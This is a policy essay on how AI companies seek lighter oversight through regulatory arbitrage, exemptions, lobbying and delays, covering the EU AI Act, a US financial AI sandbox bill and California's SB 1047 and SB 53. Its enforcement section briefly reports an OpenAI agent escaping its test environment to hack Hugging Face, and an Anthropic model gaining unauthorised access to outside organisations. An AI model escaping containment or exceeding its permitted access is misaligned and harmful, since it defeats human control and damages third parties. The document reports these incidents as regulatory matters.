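# Regulatory arbitrage and carve-outs: how AI companies seek lighter oversight

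## What regulatory arbitrage and carve-outs are

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity's location, legal form or classification so that a lighter rule applies, while the activity itself stays much the same. A carve-out exempts a named class of firms, products or acts from a duty, and is either written into a law or granted under it. A company can practise arbitrage alone under existing law, but it needs a legislator or regulator to agree to a carve-out.

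Regulatory arbitrage and carve-outs are not unique to artificial intelligence, and most of the older examples come from banking and tax planning. They matter for AI because governments have begun to write safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest and most expensive models, and these laws have limits. A duty may apply only above a threshold, such as a level of yearly revenue or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). It may cover products on sale but not research, or apply only within one jurisdiction. A company near one of these limits has a reason to work out what it would cost to be on the other side.

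### The legal definition

The legal literature usually starts from "Regulatory Arbitrage", a 2010 article by Victor Fleischer, then at the University of Colorado. Its abstract, as given in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes a common suspicion that rich and well-advised people "somehow game the system" to escape burdens that everyone else carries. Fleischer agrees and explains how they do it. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, by the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman (2019), quotes the core of his definition: the parties restructure a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". In one of Fleischer's examples, a company would keep its management costs lowest by incorporating in Delaware, but it incorporates in Bermuda so that the same business falls under a different tax law and pays less tax.

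Pollman, following Annelise Riles, separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits the unequal treatment of two things that work alike. The founders of the file-sharing service Kazaa used jurisdictional arbitrage when, after litigation in the Netherlands, they sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law. The internet radio company Pandora used categorical arbitrage when it bought an ordinary broadcast station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

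Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply this way of thinking to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Their word for the conduct is "avoision", an older coinage for behaviour on the line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. A manoeuvre counts if it keeps to the letter of the law, runs against the law's purpose and saves the firm money. They sort such manoeuvres into three tiers, according to how much of the law still applies to the firm afterwards:

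- In the scope tier, the firm gets outside the law altogether. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to mutate their plants, with similar results and no regulation.
- In the exemption tier, the firm fits itself into a class that the law excuses. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
- In the category tier, the firm accepts that the law applies but lands in a lighter class. Chrysler designed a small car of 2001 so that it counted as a light truck, for which the American environmental rules were less burdensome.

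Yew and colleagues imagine a company that adds a human reviewer to an automated system, then argues that the combination is no longer autonomous enough to be an "AI system" under the AI Act. Since people tend to over-rely on AI advice, the reviewer may remove the legal duty without removing much of the risk. Yew and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. In mid-2025 they found little documented avoision under the Act, which was still new, so they rely on precedents from other fields.

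### Evasion, lobbying and capture

Evasion breaks the law, usually with some concealment. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has practiced both arbitrage and evasion. It classified its drivers as independent contractors, which was arbitrage because it was at least a credible reading of employment law. It also built Greyball, a software tool that showed a fake version of the app to officials who were posing as customers to gather evidence against the company. Greyball was evasion because it was meant to escape enforcement and no reading of the law supported it.

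Lobbying is an attempt to change the rule. Pollman observes that Uber also campaigned for new laws, because taxi laws in most cities prohibited its business and left no gap to exploit. Most of the carve-outs that AI companies seek come about through lobbying, which is legal and often informative, since companies know things about their products that legislators do not.

A regulator or legislature is in a state of regulatory capture when the firms it oversees steer it toward their own interests. A company can ask for an exemption and get it without capturing anyone, because the officials may have accepted a good argument. Showing capture requires further evidence, such as terms that make no sense except as a benefit to the firms that asked for them.

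### Seven forms

Companies seek lighter oversight in at least seven ways.

- Relocation: Facebook changed its terms in 2018 so that its American headquarters, and no longer its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users.
- Reclassification: Uber treats a driver as a contractor, and much of employment law falls away.
- Exemption: a developer builds a system solely for scientific research, which the EU AI Act leaves out.
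- Delay: legislators keep a duty but move its starting date back, as the EU has done with parts of the AI Act.
- Preemption: Congress overrides state law, for instance by barring states from enforcing AI laws of their own.
- Immunity from suit: a bill in Illinois proposed to shield AI developers from liability for catastrophes.
- Substituted compliance: a state regulator accepts a safety report that a company wrote for another government in place of one written to the state's own rules.

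A company can relocate or reclassify on its own, but delay, preemption, immunity and substituted compliance all require a public body to act. Exemptions can work either way, because a company may fit itself into an existing one or campaign for a new one.

### When it pays

Fleischer's rule, as Pollman quotes it, is that such planning is "perfectly rational" so long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For a company that is thinking of moving, the rule becomes

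S > M + R

where S is the compliance cost it would save, M the cost of moving and R the revenue it would lose by moving. (Strictly, R should be lost revenue minus the cost of earning it, in other words lost profit. The sums below use profit.)

Suppose a developer in country A spends $30 million a year complying with A's safety law and plans five years ahead. Country B has no such law, so S, the saving from moving there, is $150 million. Moving staff and offices to B costs $60 million once, and the disruption costs $10 million a year in lost profit, or $50 million in all. The company moves because the total cost is $110 million, which leaves it $40 million ahead.

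Now suppose A turns its law into a market-access rule, which binds anyone who sells in A, wherever the product was made. If the developer moves to B but keeps selling in A, it still pays the $30 million a year, so S drops to zero and the move loses $110 million. The developer can avoid the yearly expense only if it stops selling in A. If A's customers bring in $200 million of profit a year, it would give up $1 billion over five years to save $150 million, so it stays in the market and complies. Withdrawing makes sense only if the five-year profit from A is below $150 million. A market-access rule is therefore strong when the market is large, and a small country that copies one may not get the same result.

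The AI Act is a rule of this type. As Yew and colleagues set out, it covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service in the EU, and systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. Such a rule still lets a company move users outside Europe out of its reach. Facebook did this under European privacy law when it changed its terms and moved the data of the 1.5 billion users outside Europe to another office, but it could not do the same for its European users.

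The size of M also affects which form a company chooses. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. A large company has little reason to relocate to save €400,000. But arguing that a product belongs in a lighter category may cost little more than lawyers' fees, and the product stays on sale, so R is close to zero. Reclassification should therefore be much more common than relocation. The AI Act's fines, which run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, also make a technically compliant workaround more attractive than open defiance.

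Pollman asks why there is not more arbitrage, given the many gaps between laws around the world, a question the literature mostly passes over. Part of her answer is bundling, meaning that a company cannot choose one law without also taking on the workforce, investors and legal system that come with it. Amazon did move its drone research to Canada and the United Kingdom when the American aviation regulator was slow with permits. But when it held a contest for a second headquarters, it passed over many lucrative offers and chose the Washington and New York areas, two of the most expensive in the country.

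Her answer also includes what she calls social licence, the public's willingness to let a company operate. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, citing Greyball and failures in how the company handled public safety. Uber won a licence on appeal the next year, but for a shorter period than usual and only after agreeing to an independent board to oversee its British operations. New York City capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23%, which offset part of what Uber had gained from how it classified them. Costs like these belong in R. They arrive late and are hard to estimate, and Pollman adds that they depend on the public noticing the arbitrage. The public may never notice an obscure definition in a technical law.

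### Which exemptions are justified

Companies have real arguments for lighter treatment, and some exemptions would belong in a good law even if no company had asked for them. One argument is that the burden of a duty should be proportionate to the risk it reduces. The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk and for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and go into many products) that pose a systemic risk. Drawing such a line usually requires a numerical threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises legislators to keep the ability to change both the threshold values and the measures they apply to.

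Small firms have a separate argument for lighter rules, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Spending €400,000 on compliance would take a fifth of a start-up's €2 million budget, but only 0.004% of a €10 billion budget. Without relief, a safety law can end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Research exemptions rest on the idea that a system that never leaves the laboratory exposes few people to harm, and that researchers need freedom to try things that a product team should not.

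A more general defence of arbitrage is that some of it leads to useful inventions, and some alerts legislators that they are treating similar firms differently for no good reason. In 2014 the investor Marc Andreessen went further and called for "global arbitrage", in which places would compete to free one technology each from legal obstacles. His position is coherent, but it assumes that the harm stays in the place that chose the lighter rules. That is roughly true for a drone but not for a model that anyone can use over the internet.

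Any of these reasons can also serve as cover for a favour. Four questions help to tell the difference.

1. Who qualifies? An exemption for small firms should have a size limit that a large firm cannot meet by creating a subsidiary.
2. What risk does it leave uncovered? If another rule still deals with the harm, the loss is small.
3. What does the firm owe in return? It might owe data, access for inspectors, or some other way of reaching the same goal.
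4. When does it expire? An end date forces someone to defend the exemption again with better evidence.

The Japanese whaling exemption does badly on the second and third questions. Many whales died, and the research owed in return does not seem to have limited the number. An exemption can still be justified despite one weak answer if the others are strong, but one with four weak answers would be hard to explain as anything but a favour.

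### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which selected firms test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Some sandboxes relax or waive rules during the test. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and by 2024 about 70% of EU member states had one. Regulators still disagree on whether a sandbox should relax rules or only help firms to follow them. Sandboxes are associated with higher venture investment, but policymakers report mixed results on competition, and Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work.

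The U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, a bill before Congress that is mostly about cryptocurrency, includes a proposal for a sandbox that does waive rules. Section 10509 of the 2026 substitute text would require six federal financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to each run an "AI Innovation Lab". A bank or other regulated firm could ask the lab to waive or modify a regulation for a test project, meaning a financial product, service or activity that makes substantial use of AI. A year earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) contained the same idea and provided for experiments "without expectation of enforcement actions".

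Supporters can make a good case for the clause. Many financial rules assume that a person makes the decision, and a supervised trial is one way to find out which of them still make sense when software does. The applicant must propose another way to comply with the regulation and explain how it would manage the risks. It must also suggest an end date and limits on the project's size, and argue that the project poses no systemic risk to the financial system.

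The four questions show the weaker parts. Any firm that one of the six agencies regulates can apply, including the largest banks, and the clause does not define "substantial use". Small firms get no preference.

The safeguards against uncovered risk are mixed. While a project runs, the approving agency may enforce the regulation only as the alternative plan sets out, and other financial regulators generally may not enforce it at all. Agencies keep their powers against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe or unsound practices, and they can ask a court to stop a project that presents an immediate danger to consumers. The approval process is more worrying. An agency must approve an application if the applicant shows it is "more likely than not" that the project meets the criteria. The agency has 120 days to decide and can take another 120, after which an undecided application takes effect automatically,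 so an understaffed agency could waive its own rules by missing the deadline.

In return, the public would get annual reports with aggregate findings, but the reports may not name the participating firms, so a customer could not learn from them that a lender was operating under a waiver. Each approval must carry an end date at least a year after it is granted, but firms can seek extensions, and the clause sets no maximum duration. Since the scheme is justified as temporary, it seems to me that the clause should set a maximum rather than a minimum.

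 The usual sandbox has a time limit to protect the public, while this minimum term protects the firm.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) objects that the labs would let companies obtain exemptions from consumer protection laws, putting people's privacy and financial security at risk. That is slightly broader than the bill's text, which lets a firm ask for relief from a regulation but not from the statute behind it. The objection is stronger on accountability because of the automatic approvals and anonymous reports.

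The clause is not law. It was still in the bill on September 15, 2026, when the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to move forward, short of the 60 votes needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reported that the bill had still not passed in mid-November, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive in January. Even if the bill passed, the clause would do little to change the oversight of frontier models as such, because it concerns the duties of financial firms that use AI and leaves developers' own safety duties unchanged.

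The EU's national sandboxes do better on the same questions, mainly because they grant firms less relief. The AI Act as adopted required every member state to set one up by August 2, 2026. Small firms and start-ups get priority. A provider and the national authority agree on a plan for testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market, and Ahern stresses that the legal rules continue to apply throughout. Participants who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but they remain liable for damage. Taking part also does not create a presumption that a firm's system conforms to the Act.

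Ahern worries that companies will see too little benefit in joining a sandbox, since participation is voluntary and they may fear exposing confidential information. Ahern also worries about "sandbox arbitrage". If national authorities interpret the same Act differently, a company can choose the most accommodating one, and a programme meant to help firms comply becomes another way to exploit differences between jurisdictions.

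### The frontier safety laws

Few laws bind frontier developers directly, and those that do are recent. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described New York and Illinois as considering bills on published safety protocols and yearly outside audits. Both states have since enacted frontier safety laws.

| Jurisdiction | Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages |
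| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted |

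## The EU AI Act: open models, a voluntary code and delayed duties

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose AI models. It regulated AI by use, so a company that sold software for screening job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but a company that trained a language model for no particular purpose would not. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and pass the Commission's proposals. They began to close this gap in 2022, and developers had a strong interest in how they did it.

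### OpenAI's white paper

In mid-2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed terms for applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. A provider could avoid those rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A draft report in Parliament would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that could be mistaken for human writing.

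OpenAI responded to both ideas in a white paper of September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. It argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked for changes on four points:

- Misuse: a provider should keep its exemption if it excluded high-risk uses, assessed the possibility of misuse periodically and took reasonable measures against it.
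- Generated content: Parliament should drop the clause on human-sounding text and rely on the Act's labelling rules.
- Updates: a change made for safety reasons should not trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If the change later turned out to be harmful, the provider would have to undo it.
- Work and education: drafting a job advertisement or an exam question for a person to review should not count as a high-risk use.

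Perrigo (2023) published the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* after TIME magazine obtained it through freedom of information requests. By then Parliament had adopted its own version of the Act, which did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, left out the clause on human-sounding text, and added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

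The documents show that OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but they don't show that OpenAI caused that outcome. As Perrigo notes, Microsoft and Google had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, lists Meta as another opponent of strict duties for general-purpose models.

OpenAI had a good point about misuse. If a provider loses its exemption by learning of a risk, it has a reason not to look for one. But under OpenAI's proposed wording, the provider would assess its own product and choose its own remedies, with no outside check. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate".

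### Mistral and the push for self-regulation

Parliament's June 2023 text created a separate category for "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data. All providers would have to assess and reduce the risks of these models, even those released as open source. OpenAI said it supported the separate category.

By October 2023 negotiators for Parliament and the Council were close to agreeing on tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The talks stalled on November 10, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size. In a joint paper that Reuters reported a week later, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first.

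Two start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, had much to gain. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded Mistral in Paris that spring, and its advisers and shareholders included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known developer of language models and had just announced a large investment from German companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that safety rules should apply to applications, not to the models underneath them.

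The governments similarly argued that the law should regulate how people use a model, because its risks depend on that use. They also had an industrial motive, since a young European company would have to pay for compliance from investors' money, while Google or Microsoft could pay from profits.

But a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it and usually cannot retrain it. A law that regulates only applications puts the duty on the firms least able to fix a dangerous capability, and each of them has to find the same flaw separately.

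Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023 that kept binding duties for models, so the push had failed in its main aim. France kept objecting until the member states unanimously approved the text in February 2024. The final law still had several provisions that suited Mistral, including a lower tier with light duties and no risk assessments, an exemption for open models, and a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance. The three governments' intervention can explain only some of this, because tiers were already under discussion before they intervened.

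Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Mistral also released its strongest model without publishing the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour). Some members of Parliament complained that the case for protecting a European champion had served an American company. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how companies and governments bargain over AI rules, count Mistral as a case of partial regulatory capture in the EU. The evidence for capture is weak, because France and Germany had their own economic reasons and there is an independent argument for each concession.

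### Two tiers of duties

Since August 2, 2025, the Act has imposed basic duties on providers of general-purpose models and further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Models with systemic risk are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and which could therefore cause harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

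| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| An EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
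| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The last row lists most of the duties that matter for frontier safety. A provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply with their duties.

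### The open-source exemption

To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission ruled out licences that allow only research or that make very large users ask for separate permission. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for such permission, so on the Commission's reading Llama does not qualify as open source.

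A qualifying provider does not have to write technical documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative. The two duties about training data still apply because publishing the weights does not reveal what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright.

Legislators ended the exemption at the systemic-risk tier for a related reason. Anyone can examine a published model, which makes some of the paperwork redundant, but publication does not prove that the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities beforehand. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, add that protective measures may be harder to apply after an open model is released. In 2024, Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with that much computation would carry the full set of duties even under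 a fully open-source licence.

Supporters of the exemption point out that outsiders can study an open model without the developer's permission, and that researchers have done so to find flaws and develop safety methods. A small company can adapt an open model and keep running it even if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. Many open models come from universities and volunteers, who would struggle to meet a regulator's documentation standards and might stop publishing.

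Critics point out that a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It can correct a closed model or cut off an abusive customer, but every downloaded copy of an open model keeps working as released. Users can also cheaply remove much of a model's safety training by training it a little further. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a year later, an order to withdraw the model would apply to the original provider but would not disable the existing copies.

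The second argument is strong for the most capable models, and the Act largely accepts it by applying the full duties to them. Below that tier, the exemption removes documentation duties but keeps the copyright duties. That seems a modest loss in exchange for wider access, since the public gets the model itself. The exemption's weakness is that it has no end date. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, it will cover models that legislators did not have in mind, unless the Commission designates them or changes the threshold.

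### The Code of Practice

The law describes the duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has three chapters:

- Transparency: a standard form on which a provider documents its model.
- Copyright: commitments to respect websites' machine-readable refusals, to reduce the risk of infringing outputs and to handle complaints.
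- Safety and security: only for providers of systemic-risk models, and by far the longest.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. It must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Before release, it sends the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days.

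A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance instead of devising its own method. The Commission also promised signatories a lighter administrative burden, and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the code does not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, state this expressly and describe the code's legal effect as limited.

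France, Germany and Italy had proposed a code in place of binding duties, but the EU adopted the code as a way of meeting such duties. A company that declines to sign it still has the duties and must show that it meets them in some other way.

About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI. Google signed but said it still feared the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, because the safety chapter expands one short article into dozens of detailed measures. But a company that objected only to the extra detail could have proposed its own way of meeting the article, and Meta did not publish a comparable plan when it refused.

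xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This was an odd choice for a company in search of the lightest oversight, because the chapter it accepted is the most demanding one. It makes more sense as a defence against copyright claims. In terms of frontier safety, Meta's refusal is the larger loss. It left one of the biggest developers outside the common format for risk reports, and the AI Office has to obtain by request what signatories have promised to send.

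### Keeping models out of Europe

A developer can also respond to a market-access rule by withholding its product. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning and said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Meta went further in July 2024, announcing that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When the first of these models came out that September, the licence denied rights to individuals living in the EU and to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models. The Llama 4 licence of April 2025 repeated the restriction.

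The immediate dispute was about privacy law. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta then organised an open letter in which dozens of companies and researchers asked the EU for faster and more consistent decisions on data. Withholding a model was another way to add pressure, and Meta lost little direct revenue by doing so because it gave Llama away. A company that sells subscriptions would lose customers.

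Meta later got much of what it wanted. It launched a text-only version of its assistant in the EU in March 2025 and began training on public European posts that May, after the Irish regulator raised no further objection and a German court refused to stop it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending privacy law to make such training easier to justify, in a separate bill that Parliament was still working on in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. It is hard to know how much withholding models contributed, because Meta had also changed its notices and objection procedure, and other companies wanted the same clarification. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models still took effect on time.

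Lancieri and colleagues also mention that Apple delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They treat such delays as a reason to doubt that the Act will become a worldwide standard through the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start within weeks. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

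The official reason for the delay was that companies and regulators were not ready. Companies were supposed to show that high-risk systems complied by following technical standards, but the standards bodies had not finished writing them. Some countries had also yet to appoint the authorities that would supervise the rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that both industry and member states had raised these concerns. They were factual and easy to check, which makes this delay easier to defend than most.

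The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on November 19, would have started the high-risk duties a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and they reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its formal vote on June 16. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the original high-risk deadline.

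| Duty | Original start | Proposed in November 2025 | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | By December 2, 2027, at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | By August 2, 2028, at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
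| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change | No change |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | August 2, 2026 | No change | No change |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes several points on which legislators were stricter than the Commission. They added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They also restored a strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. Companies still have to register systems that fall within a listed use but that they have judged not to be high-risk, although the form is shorter. Other changes eased requirements, moving AI in machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules to a separate machinery law and giving member states an extra year, until August 2, 2027,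 to open their regulatory sandboxes.

The delay lets some products stay exempt even after the rules start. A high-risk system already on the market by then does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. Under the EU regulation, selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the first sale. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

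None of this reduced the duties on frontier developers. The Omnibus did not change the articles that set out the two tiers or their starting date. It strengthened supervision of products such as chatbots by giving the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the office can inspect business premises, demand access, and fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. However, the Commission lost its power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU.

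### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. It gained that power on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and that it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is very few people to check the safety work of the world's largest AI developers, and the Omnibus says only that the office should have adequate resources.

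The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) but did not name the recipients, so it is impossible to tell whether Meta received extra questions because it refused to sign the code.

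In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews, reported that the AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Both companies had signed the whole code, but this did not spare them scrutiny after the incidents.

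On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But by early December 2026 there had been no public report of a fine or recall under the new powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described civil society groups urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

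The companies may also have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. If a model was still in testing when it broke out, its developer can argue that the duties had not yet begun. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers contest its reach. The Commission can answer that a provider with systemic-risk models already on sale must manage the risks of its work as a whole, but the exemption's wording makes this argument harder to make than the developer's. OpenAI did not rely on the exemption at first. Euractiv reported that the company had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act.

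## California and New York: how frontier safety bills were narrowed

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, which requires much less of the same companies.

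### The vetoed bill and the signed law

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the second bill, calls that bill "much narrower" than the first.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some large modifications of them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
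| Testing | Assess the model before release and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the risk assessments for each new model; no required tests and no ban on release |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down completely, in place before training | No duty |
| Audits | Yearly, by an independent auditor | No duty, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
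| Liability | The attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders | Civil penalties only; existing rights to sue stay as they were |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
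| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, and the state could have sued over a release that fell short of that standard. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. This gives legal force to promises that several developers had already made voluntarily. A company can still weaken its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

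Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computing power for a training run could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, based on percentages that the law firm Pillsbury set out while the bill was on Newsom's desk. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue above which a company can be fined. But SB 1047's fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for failing to publish its framework even if no one has been hurt.

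### Where the changes came from

Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. This second objection better explains SB 53, which mostly replaced strict standards with disclosure. The bill kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test, so the worry about smaller models does not explain its design.

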